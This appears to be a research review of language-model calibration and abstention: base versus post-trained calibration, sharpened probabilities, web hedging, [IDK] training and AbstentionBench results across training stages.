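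The P(IK) results show that pretraining leaves a network with enough information to learn to estimate whether it knows an answer, but not that a base model has such an estimate ready to report. To get the estimate, the researchers trained the whole network on thousands of labels about its own successes and failures. Getting the model to tell a user its estimate is a further step. The researchers also tried training the model to state its confidence as a percentage in words, but dropped the idea after early experiments on new tasks showed no major gains.

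### Why a base model should be calibrated about meaning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence by sampling a model's answers and grouping them by meaning, without adding a new output or asking the model whether an answer is true. They put five example questions with answers in the prompt, added a new question, and sampled 50 answers at the model's own probabilities. "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. For the mathematics questions, a program usually extracted and compared the final answers, and for the rest, another language model did the grouping.

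In symbols, if B assigns each possible text z to a group, the model's probability for group k on question x is

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

A model's semantic confidence is the probability of its most likely answer, counting answers with the same meaning as one. The share of samples in the largest group estimates this probability. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the estimate is 70%. If the model is semantically calibrated, the largest group holds the right answer for 70% of the questions with 70% confidence.

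Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple argue that minimising next-token loss should calibrate a model's confidence about meaning, even though pretraining doesn't explicitly target this. Suppose that, on some set of questions, a model gives 70% of its probability to one group of answers with the same meaning, but that group is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every text in the group by 6/7 and of every other text by 4/3 would lower the model's confidence to 60% and keep the total probability at 1. The loss, −log p of the correct text, would rise by 0.154 when the group is right and fall by 0.288 when it is wrong. On average it would fall by 0.6 × (−0.154) + 0.4 × 0.288, or about 0.023. So if a model is miscalibrated about meaning, a simple correction would make it better at predicting text, and pretraining should already have made that correction.

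The exact theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no way of scaling its top group's probability up or down according to its confidence would lower its loss. This holds for any grouping of texts, whether by meaning or by something arbitrary like the number of letters, so the theorem can't by itself explain why models should be calibrated about meaning in particular.

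That part of the argument is a conjecture, supported by proofs of weaker claims. Training will probably find a correction only if the network can learn it easily. Because the network writes one token at a time, it must start correcting at the first token, which requires a forecast of how likely its full answer is to mean Paris. Making this forecast doesn't require knowing whether Paris is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a network with such forecasts at each point in its answer would need only a small additional circuit to make the correction. For a simple factual question, a large network seems easily capable of such a forecast.

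According to the theory, calibration may fail when a model is trained on something other than next-token loss, such as a reward. It may also fail with chain-of-thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering and usually can't predict its answer at the start. Other possible failures are on questions unlike the pretraining text and on subjects where that text is systematically wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where a model that matches its pretraining text would be confident about the misconceptions.

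### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of their four question sets were mathematical, and the others were TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When base models answered directly, in a word or a full sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Their accuracy did not correlate with their calibration error. The SimpleQA results are informative because the questions are so hard. A model that gets few of them right can be calibrated only if its 50 answers to a question usually scatter over several meanings, which is the pattern expected for unfamiliar people in the birthday example.

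Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Their sampled answers agreed with each other more often than they were right. (Instruction tuning sometimes means only supervised fine-tuning, but an "instruct" model has usually been through every stage of post-training.) Chain-of-thought also harmed calibration on mathematics, but it made base models underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual chains of reasoning went wrong, so the answer's share of the samples was lower than its chance of being right.

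To test the mechanism, the researchers trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to output the distribution of that model's answers without reasoning first. They did this for all three answer styles on the grade-school problems, for 15 cases in total. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on learned the distribution well. In the chain-of-thought cases, and when the smallest model answered in sentences, the add-on learned poorly and the original model was poorly calibrated. The pattern fits the theory, though 15 cases from one model family on one dataset are limited evidence.

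If the theory is right, a base model predicts its own answers before it writes the first word, and when it doesn't know, the prediction is spread over many answers. This is close to the internal estimate a model needs in order to abstain. But researchers calculated the semantic confidence in these experiments from 50 replies. Someone who reads only one reply sees a definite answer, with no sign that the other 49 were different. The examples in the prompts also showed the model how to answer but not how to decline.

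The measurement also depends on the wording of the question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found that a model can give quite different distributions of answers to paraphrases of the same question. Sampling across paraphrases gave a better guide to which answers were right. Some of a model's apparent uncertainty about a fact is therefore specific to one wording of the question.

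### Following calibration through training

The best-known comparison of a model before and after post-training is the pair of GPT-4 charts that Kalai and colleagues reprinted from OpenAI's 2023 technical report. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that the report documents the rise in expected calibration error (ECE) but doesn't examine how the probabilities changed. Two charts of one model also can't show which stage of post-training caused the rise.

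Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured calibration at more points in training. For pretraining, they used Pythia, a family of eight base models with published checkpoints. On ordinary text, calibration improved very early in training and then stayed good, while accuracy kept rising. When the models had to produce the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, calibration depended more on model size and the amount of training.

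On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy stayed barely above chance while calibration mostly improved. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of what they can do. A simpler explanation is that a model guessing among four options becomes calibrated once it gives each a probability of about 25%. It could do this for every question without distinguishing those it can answer from those it can't. These results show that pretraining reduces unjustified confidence, but not that it produces useful confidence estimates.

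Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on equal-sized samples from two sets of instructions and responses: Alpaca, written by a GPT model, and OpenAssistant, written by volunteers. Training on Alpaca harmed calibration more. Training on OpenAssistant improved calibration on MMLU during the first pass through the data but worsened it on later passes. They attribute the difference to Alpaca's responses being more alike. Calibration suffered much less when they used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of additional ones. Adding RLHF to the Alpaca model caused no significant further harm.

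Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version that also had DPO was much worse. Their theory gives no reason to expect supervised fine-tuning to harm calibration, because it uses the same loss as pretraining. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, seem to contradict these findings. They fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on instructions without preference training or reinforcement learning, and calibration on MMLU still got clearly worse.

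The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Zhu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used the probabilities of individual tokens, while Nakkiran and colleagues used agreement between whole answers. Fine-tuning can also easily break two conditions of the theory, that the questions are similar to the training text and that training stops before the loss on new text starts to rise. Three passes through a small set of instructions may well go beyond that point, which would explain why the damage grew with each pass. Huang and colleagues reduced the damage with label smoothing, which changes the loss so that the model learns to leave a little probability on tokens other than the one in the example. This had almost no effect on accuracy, so the model didn't need to be overconfident to follow instructions.

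The RLHF result from Zhu and colleagues is also weaker than it looks. They started from a model that training on Alpaca had already made overconfident, and they did the reinforcement learning with LoRA, which had limited the damage to calibration earlier.

### Six base models and their assistants

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) is a more recent comparison that covers current models. It tests whether poor calibration comes from post-training or from the chat template, the format in which assistants receive conversations, which marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The paper compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, and tests the tuned versions with and without the template. The table gives the ECE in each case, and the accuracy with the template.

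| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, no template | Instruction-tuned, with template | Accuracy with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 74% |

Instruction tuning raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the template brought the total increase to 15.8 points, so most of the change comes from the training. The increase before the template varied widely between models. It was only 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B but 32 for Gemma 3 4B, and the average without Gemma 3 4B is about 9. These models went through several kinds of post-training before release, so the comparison can't separate the effects of supervised examples, preferences and rewards.

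Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, so the models hadn't forgotten the answers. With the template, Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 42 points. A model would get these scores if it gave nearly 100% probability to its chosen option on every question, whether or not it knew the answer. The accuracy and ECE of the 27-billion-parameter version, also with the template, similarly add up to about 99%.

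### Sharpened probabilities

In sharpening, or polarisation, a model's preferred answer stays the same after post-training, but its probability moves towards 100% and the probabilities of the other answers move towards zero. Müller and colleagues found this in many instruction-tuned models across five families and four multiple-choice tests, although Mistral's models were an exception.

Rewards are one likely cause of overconfidence after post-training. Suppose a base model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, and these are the true chances of each being right. It would be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) if it sampled at those probabilities, and 70% of the time if it always gave the first answer. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the model to put all its probability on the first answer. The next-token loss penalises this heavily on questions where the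 second answer was right, but a reward for correctness has no such penalty. Raters or reward models that score confident answers higher would push the model further in the same direction.

Sharpening could leave the information about confidence intact on a different scale, or it could destroy it. One way to tell is to adjust the temperature, a number T that makes a distribution flatter or sharper:

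$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a higher T brings them closer together. The adjustment is the same for every question, so it can't add information about which ones the model can answer correctly.

Suppose that a base model is well calibrated on questions with two options, and that post-training sharpens its probabilities as a temperature of 0.4 would. Its 60% becomes 73%, its 80% becomes 97% and its 90% becomes 99.6%. These are overconfident but still in the right order, and a temperature of 2.5 would restore the original values exactly. Kadavath and colleagues found something close to this in an early RLHF assistant built on their base models. It looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Since the same temperature worked for all three, post-training had probably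 distorted mainly the scale of the model's confidence. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could fix.

Sharpening changes when a model abstains, even if the model still ranks its answers in the same order of confidence. In the example, a model that follows a rule to decline below 75% confidence would answer any question on which its real chance of being right was above about 61%. A developer who knew about the distortion could restore the intended behaviour by raising the threshold to 94%. Without this correction, the assistant would guess too often, although its internal estimate would still separate safer guesses from riskier ones.

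A successful temperature adjustment doesn't prove that a model kept its estimate of whether it is right through post-training. If a model gives 99% to its answer on every two-option question and is right on two-thirds of them, a suitable temperature will turn each 99% into 67%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in choosing which questions to answer. When questions have more than two options, changing the temperature can also change which answers get the most confidence relative to those on other questions, because the effect depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Researchers therefore have to check directly whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

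The evidence that this ranking survives post-training is fairly good for some assistants. Kumaran and colleagues found a reliable ranking in GPT-4o despite its poor calibration. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated But Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025) reports a similar finding. Neither result guarantees that the ranking survives in a model as sharpened as Gemma 3 4B.

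Müller and colleagues also found that token probabilities differ among models trained to reason at length before answering. In OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, the final probabilities collapsed onto one option, much as in other instruction-tuned models. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the reasoning covered several options and the final probabilities stayed more spread out, with calibration about as good as in their base models or better. The results varied by developer rather than by model size, which suggests that training choices matter, but the developers haven't published enough detail to identify which ones.

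Müller and colleagues then compared ways of measuring confidence in long answers to scientific questions. Only answer consistency, the share of sampled replies that reach the same conclusion, worked well. They conclude that semantic calibration survives in long reasoning, which seems to conflict with the poor results that Nakkiran and colleagues got from chain-of-thought and instruction-tuned models. But Müller and colleagues relied partly on the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be perfect even when confidence is always too high. If answers with 50%, 70% and 90% agreement were right 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the correlation would be 1. The two sets of results are compatible if post-training and reasoning distort confidence levels but more confident answers still tend to be right more often.

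### Confidence in words

If post-training distorts token probabilities, one could instead ask the assistant how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tried this in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, they found that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. This would be an important exception to the damage from post-training, since stated confidence is what users see.

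Newer work mostly disagrees. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their six instruction-tuned models to state their confidence as a percentage and, separately, as a phrase from "very low" to "very high". With the chat template, the ECE of the percentages ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 for the same models' answer probabilities. The phrases were also worse than the answer probabilities in all six models. Müller and colleagues found that models tend to repeat a few high numbers, and that in instruction-tuned models these numbers were unrelated to accuracy. Some reasoning models did slightly better, most clearly gpt-oss.

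The comparison with Tian and colleagues isn't fair, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options for each question, as if the model had chosen each in turn, and three of the four are always wrong. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for every answer and would get 75% of the questions right. Its ECE is 15 points if it is asked only about the answers it would choose, but 65 points if it is asked about every option, because only 25% of the options are right. This could explain much of the gap between the old result and the new ones, though the models are different too. The stricter test still exposes a real failure, because when a model gives 90% confidence for each of four incompatible answers, those figures aren't estimates of whether each answer is right.

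Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that stated confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They put identical answers in either the assistant's turn or the user's. The models' stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as their own, and P(True) was 16 points higher. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency. Putting the answer in the user's message improved calibration without retraining. The question and answer were the same in both cases, so the bias can't come from knowledge about the question.

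Post-training isn't the only reason that models' stated confidence is poorly calibrated. The six base models also did badly when they had to give a percentage, with an ECE between 0.17 and 0.52. On the same questions and options, their P(True) had an ECE between 0.02 and 0.19, and it was better calibrated than the stated percentage in every model. Pretraining had given them a usable estimate of whether an answer was right, but not the ability to state it. The likely reason is the same as for "I don't know", which is that someone who writes "I'm 90% sure" on the web is describing their own confidence, not the network's.

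## What web text teaches about admitting ignorance

People who write "I don't know" on the web are describing their own ignorance, but a base model could still learn something useful from them if they mostly wrote it about subjects where the model is also weak. Whether they do depends partly on who admits ignorance in writing.

### Who writes "I don't know"

Most people who can't answer a question on a forum don't reply. Suppose 1,000 people read a question and 100 of them know the answer. If one in ten of those who know replies with the answer, and one in a thousand of the others writes "I don't know", the page gets an average of ten answers and 0.9 admissions of ignorance. Only about 8% of the replies are then admissions of ignorance, although 90% of the readers didn't know the answer.

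This selection problem makes admissions rare, but their share of the replies still indicates how few readers know the answer. If only 10 of the 1,000 readers know it, the page gets about one answer and one admission, so admissions rise from a twelfth of the replies to half. A base model could copy this pattern without estimating its own knowledge. The pattern is probably weaker on real websites, because many obscure questions get no reply and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, deletes replies that don't try to answer. Quizzes and exam papers with answer keys contain almost no admissions, so a base model prompted with a list of questions and answers is continuing a kind of text in which every question has an answer.

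Even when people admit ignorance, the answer often follows soon after. On a help forum, the person who writes "I don't know why this fails" is usually the one asking, and the explanation comes further down the page. The network trains on both the question and the explanation. In novels and interviews, people mostly say "I don't know" about their own plans and feelings, which are not what users ask assistants about. These points are inferred from how people write, and there is little direct evidence from corpora to check them against.

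### Hedges in questions and answers

*Navigating the Grey Area*, by Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), has the closest thing to a count of how often web text admits ignorance. They searched the Stack Exchange section of The Pile, a public pretraining dataset from 2020, for five expressions of uncertainty, such as "it could be", and seven of certainty, such as "I'm sure". The table gives the number per million words, with the most common phrase of each kind on its own row.

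| Expression | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" | 162 | 303 |
| Four other expressions of uncertainty | 60 | 133 |
| "I know" | 245 | 69 |
| Six other expressions of certainty | 35 | 35 |

People who answer questions hedge about twice as often as people who ask them, whether or not "I think" is counted. Zhou and colleagues also report that expressions of certainty are more than twice as common in questions as in answers, but that difference comes entirely from "I know". The other six certainty phrases are equally common in both. A search for "I know" would also pick up "as far as I know" and "how do I know if", neither of which expresses certainty.

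Phrases that express certainty or doubt often don't mean what they appear to mean. In a sample of posts, the researchers found 34 questions where people used "I'm sure" to admit ignorance or to fit in with the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In 25 of the sampled answers, people used "I think" to give an instruction or a correction politely. Of the 100 passages the researchers read containing "100%", only three expressed complete certainty, while 44 negated the figure, as in "I'm not 100% sure".

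The count did not include "I don't know", so the figures describe how people hedge the answers they give, not how often they decline to answer. Hedging in this text, at least, is a poor guide to accuracy for a model to learn from. On Stack Exchange, the people trying to answer the question hedge the most.

Zhou and colleagues then inserted 50 such phrases between trivia questions and the model's answers. The original GPT-3, a base model, was right 47% of the time after expressions of uncertainty and 40% after expressions of certainty, averaged over four sets of questions. In a set of 53 questions about capital cities, it got every answer right after many of the phrases, but only 14% right after "We realize it's". Its weights clearly held the capitals, so the phrase changed only its output. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model imitates the way people use these phrases. This is plausible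 but untested, since they didn't alter any training text, and OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-3 on The Pile.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried to teach GPT-3 to hedge its less certain answers. They put about 50 answered questions in the prompt and added a hedge wherever GPT-3 had given the correct answer a probability below 50%. On 100 new trivia questions, GPT-3 was right on 74% of the answers it hedged and 83% of the others. When the examples instead added expressions of certainty to the answers above 50%, accuracy was about the same with the phrase (80%) as without it (79%). So a base model can learn from a few examples to hedge its weaker answers, but only slightly, and here it learned to do so from examples the researchers had labelled using its own probabilities.

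### Confidence without any words for doubt

A network can become less confident about unfamiliar subjects even when nobody in its training text expresses doubt. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, with 44 million parameters by default, on biographies of invented people. Each biography stated six facts, such as the person's birthplace and employer. The researchers constantly reworded the biographies so that the models had to learn the facts rather than the sentences.

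The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Its performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal guesser who knows those frequencies but nothing about any individual. During this plateau, the network built the mechanism for looking up a fact by a person's name. It then began to learn facts about particular people.

The model began making confident errors at the same time as it acquired this knowledge. The researchers tested it on 16,000 people who were not in its training text. An ideal model would use the overall frequencies for these people, which would keep its loss at the plateau level. Shortly after the plateau ended, the model's loss on them rose above that level. For example, suppose there are four equally common birthplaces. A model with no information about individuals would give each one a probability of 25%, for a loss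 of 1.39. If a model instead gives 70% to one city and 10% to each of the others, and the favored city is right only a quarter of the time, its average loss is higher, at 1.82.

The model was still less confident about unseen people than about people in its training data. Its top answer had a lower probability, and the remaining probability was more spread out. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that one could detect errors about unseen people to some extent, though they call this part of their work preliminary. Learning facts about some people and not others is therefore enough to produce a usable difference in confidence, even without text in which people admit ignorance.

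The overconfidence may be worse here than in a real base model. Every person in the training text appeared repeatedly, so training never penalised the model for being too confident about an unfamiliar one. On the web, new names appear throughout training, and next-word prediction penalises a confident wrong guess about each. The result is compatible with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models, because their theory makes an exception for questions unlike the training text.

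Teaching the model the missing facts afterwards was difficult. When the researchers fine-tuned it on new people, it forgot much of what it knew about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. Since developers can't simply fill a model's gaps during post-training, the model still needs to be able to say it doesn't know.

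### Tying "I don't know" to the model's own errors

Because people on the web can't know what a particular network will later fail to predict, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, changed the training objective instead of the text. They added a new token, [IDK], to a base model's vocabulary and continued its pretraining on ordinary text. Whenever the model's top prediction was wrong, they moved part of the target from the correct token to [IDK]. The share they moved is

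$$\lambda = \Pi \left(1 - \frac{p(\text{correct token})}{\max_i p(i)}\right)$$

where the denominator is the probability of the model's top prediction and Π is a cap, which they set at one half. The loss for a wrong prediction is then

$$-(1-\lambda)\log p(\text{correct token}) \;-\; \lambda \log p(\text{[IDK]})$$

Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", and the model's prediction for the last word gives Germany 50% and France 20%. Then λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.3, and the training target is 70% France and 30% [IDK]. When the top prediction is correct, λ is zero, and the loss is the usual one plus a penalty, −log(1 − p([IDK])), for any probability the model gives [IDK].

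Cohen and colleagues call λ an uncertainty factor, but it measures how much more probability the model gives a wrong answer than the correct one, so it is largest when the model is confidently wrong. If the model gave Germany, the wrong answer, 90% and France, the correct one, 1%, λ would be 0.49. If it gave Germany 25% and France 20%, λ would be only 0.1.

[IDK] can become the model's top prediction when the model hasn't learned which token is correct, even though the correct token always keeps at least half of the target. For people whose birthdays the model hasn't learned, the correct date varies from person to person, while [IDK] stays the same. If λ averages 0.3, the model should put about 30% probability on [IDK] and about 0.2% on each date.

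The table shows how about a billion tokens of this training changed Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. The figures are percentages of all questions, calculated from the published precision and recall. PopQA is a set of questions about facts of varying popularity.

| Version of Mistral 7B | TriviaQA: right, wrong, declined | PopQA: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52, 48, 0 | 36, 64, 0 |
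| Same extra text, ordinary loss | 52, 48, 0 | 35, 65, 0 |
| Original, declines below a confidence threshold | 41, 17, 42 | 21, 11, 68 |
| Original, answers only if most samples agree in meaning | 53, 24, 23 | 20, 9, 70 |
| [IDK] training | 52, 20, 28 | 20, 6, 74 |

On TriviaQA, the new objective removed more than half of the wrong answers without reducing the number of right ones. Training with the ordinary loss on the same sample of text changed almost nothing, so the improvement came from the objective, not the text. Cohen and colleagues describe the loss of knowledge as small, but on PopQA the share of right answers fell by about 15 points from 36, which means the model abstained on many questions it could have answered correctly.

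In the fourth row, the original base model did nearly as well as the retrained one when a program sampled several answers and accepted one only if a majority agreed. Most of the information needed for abstention was therefore already in the base model's spread of answers. The [IDK] training made that information available in a single prediction, which supports the intermediate view.

Without the cap and the penalty, the model learned to put most of its probability on [IDK] everywhere. Training also failed on the two smallest models, which were Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters. They initially gave the new token a probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous. We can't conclude much from this failure about whether small models can estimate what they know.

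Retraining may also have led Mistral to express ignorance in ordinary words. In 16% of a sample of 200 failures, the retrained model wrote text such as "unknown" or "mystery" instead of an answer. But Cohen and colleagues give no comparable figure for the original model, which may have written such words too.

The experiment shows that training on raw text can teach abstention if the objective accounts for the model's own errors, but not that ordinary pretraining does. The researchers also started from finished base models and didn't turn the resulting models into assistants, so nobody knows whether the behaviour would survive post-training.

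### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to train two base models on the same corpus, with admissions of ignorance removed from one copy, then give both the same post-training and compare when the two assistants abstain. A limited search found no study that does this, and none that adds or rewrites expressions of uncertainty during pretraining. It is therefore an open question how much web text that admits ignorance contributes to an assistant's "I don't know."

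If the behaviour is mainly inherited, the assistant from the filtered corpus should abstain less, or at worse moments. If post-training mainly teaches it, the two assistants should behave much alike. The intermediate view also predicts little difference, because the estimate doesn't depend on anyone admitting ignorance in the text. So the experiment could provide strong evidence against inheritance of the words and habits, but telling the other two views apart would also require measuring each base model's confidence. The filtering would be difficult too, because deleting every sentence that contains "I don't know" would leave "no idea", "nobody is sure" and less direct admissions.

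### Assistant text in base models

One advantage of the Pile and GPT-3 as evidence about human writing is that both date from 2020, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People have since posted large numbers of chatbot replies online, where crawlers can collect them. It is unclear how much of this material recent crawls contain, but some processing may favour it. For Olmo 3's midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues crawled scientific, educational and general websites between September 2024 and June 2025, and kept only the 2.83% of the material that their quality classifier scored highest. That classifier favours text resembling ChatGPT logs, so it could easily have selected pages with pasted chatbot replies.

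Midtraining adds assistant text on purpose. When Ettinger and colleagues included the Tülu 3 conversations, they left out the special markers that separate chat turns and joined the messages with blank lines, so the conversations look like ordinary web text. A researcher who tests the base model without a chat template, by typing a plain question followed by a blank line, is therefore using the same format as the assistant replies in its training data. The mix also contains reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote for tasks meant to exercise self-awareness and evaluation, among other skills, though these tasks were about mathematics and programming.

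When choosing the mix, the developers also gave candidate midtrained models a round of supervised fine-tuning and tested the results. The training text for a base model developed this way is therefore chosen partly because it helps produce a good assistant.

Olmo isn't unusual in this. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose last stage of main pretraining, about 1.1 trillion tokens, introduced instruction and reasoning datasets. Hugging Face's separate training-data disclosure also lists synthetic textbooks and mathematics in the pretraining corpus. A midtraining phase of about 140 billion tokens followed, and it included reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, in a chat format. Supervised fine-tuning started only after this and used about 8 billion tokens. Hugging Face doesn't make clear whether the version released as the base model includes the reasoning phase.

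These amounts matter because post-training is much smaller. *OLMoTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for finding passages in the training data that match a model's reply, gives the totals for OLMo 2 32B, an earlier model from the same institute. Pretraining used 4,575 billion tokens, midtraining added 34 billion and post-training 1.6 billion. If even a tenth of the midtraining text were questions and answers or instructions, the base model would have seen about twice as much of it as there was text in all of post-training. The tool could also show at which stage a phrase like "I don't have information about" occurs in the data, but not what taught the model when to use it.

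If a recent base model says "I don't know" at sensible moments, it may have learned to do so from assistant text in its training data, so this is only weak evidence that the behavior comes from human text. But if the model rarely abstains despite having trained on assistant text, this is good evidence that human web text alone isn't enough to teach abstention. Similarly, a small difference between a base model and its chat version could mean that post-training does little, or that midtraining had already taught some of what post-training would otherwise teach.

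The comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues has the same problem. They measure later Tülu 3 checkpoints against a Llama 3.1 base model, and Meta hasn't released that model's training data. Olmo's checkpoints from before midtraining would make a cleaner starting point, although the web pages in their training data may still include chatbot replies. Models that predate ChatGPT avoid this problem. Kadavath and colleagues published their work on Anthropic's base models in July 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the good calibration they found can't be a copy of ChatGPT's behaviour.

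## Abstention at each stage of training

Putting the same questions to checkpoints saved before and after a stage of training can show how that stage affects abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. They sort the questions that call for abstention into six scenarios. In some, nobody knows the answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others have a false premise ("When did George Orwell write 'The Adventures of Tom Sawyer'?"), depend on personal opinion, or have an answer that changed after the model's training. In the fifth scenario, underspecified context, the passage or problem lacks a fact needed for the answer, like the dog's weight in the prednisone question. In the sixth, underspecified intent, the question itself is unclear, as when someone asks when "we" last missed a basketball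 tournament without naming the team.

None of these scenarios matches the question about the 2010 award, so the benchmark mostly tests whether a model detects a problem with the question.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its verdicts matched the researchers' labels on 88% of a test sample. The definition of abstention is broad. It includes answering "Leopards don't have wings" when asked whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, and setting out several views in reply to a subjective question. The judge could also see whether each question called for abstention. The judge was told that this label might be wrong, but seeing it may still have made it more likely to count replies as abstentions. This would probably affect the overall level of the scores more than the differences between checkpoints.

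### Tülu 3 from base model to assistant

The Allen Institute for AI built its Tülu 3 assistants on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The table shows each checkpoint's average abstention recall over all the datasets and average accuracy on answerable questions. The last row shows Meta's own assistant, which started from the same base models.

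| Checkpoint | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

DPO raised abstention recall by 10 points at both model sizes. SFT raised it by 8 points in the larger model and lowered it by 1 in the smaller one, but that 1-point drop is an average of gains and losses. Kirichenko and colleagues report that recall mostly rose during SFT and DPO but fell sharply during SFT for underspecified contexts, which account for 12 of the 20 datasets. They suggest that the SFT data contained few such prompts. A model trained on many solvable problems and hardly any unsolvable ones could easily learn to try to solve whatever it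 is given. The researchers didn't test this explanation by adding underspecified prompts to the data.

The RLVR stage, which rewarded models for answering mathematics questions correctly and following checkable instructions, lowered recall by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 in the larger. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding definite answers leads models to give them even to questions that have none. The direction of the change fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading, but the change is small given that the judge misclassifies about one reply in eight.

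Developers apply the stages in a fixed order, so the figures for DPO show its effect on a model that has already had SFT, and the figures for RLVR show its effect after both. Each stage also uses its own prompts, so a change in abstention may come from the new data rather than the new method.

The comparison with the base models is the least reliable part. Kirichenko and colleagues applied chat templates only to the instruction-tuned models, so the base models presumably had to continue a bare question. The base models answered only 42% and 50% of the answerable questions correctly, far fewer than the instruction-tuned models built from them, which suggests that many of their replies weren't proper answers. A rambling continuation can look evasive to a judge without admitting ignorance. If the judge counted such replies as abstentions, SFT could lower the measured recall just by teaching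 a model to reply clearly.

Comparing finished assistants avoids this problem. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained on 66% of the questions that called for it, and the final Tülu 3 8B on 51%. They share a base model, so the 15-point difference must come from post-training. At 70 billion parameters, Tülu 3 is 2 points ahead of Llama. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that model size has almost no effect on abstention. This holds for Meta's assistants, which abstained on 66%, 64% and 68% of these questions at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, but Tülu 3's rate was 15 points higher at 70 billion than at 8 billion. So the effect of size also seems to depend on the post-training recipe.

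### Models trained to reason

In AbstentionBench, recall drops most in models trained to reason at length. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B had a recall of 0.46, compared with 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the model its developers started from. The recall of s1.1 32B was 0.43, compared with 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. The 24% drop that Kirichenko and colleagues report is the average of these two drops, so it is in percentage points. Relative to their original recall, the models lost 30% and 39%.

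Reasoning models did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects they train on most. When facts needed to solve a problem were deleted, the models often made up replacements. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, helped it solve more answerable problems, but its recall stayed flat or fell. However, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69, and changing its reasoning effort had mixed effects.

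Both models learned to reason by imitating another model's text, so these drops don't directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Part of the drop may also come from the prompt. To get a final reply, the researchers cut off the reasoning and appended "Final Answer", which encourages a definite answer. They didn't give the instruction-tuned models this cue.

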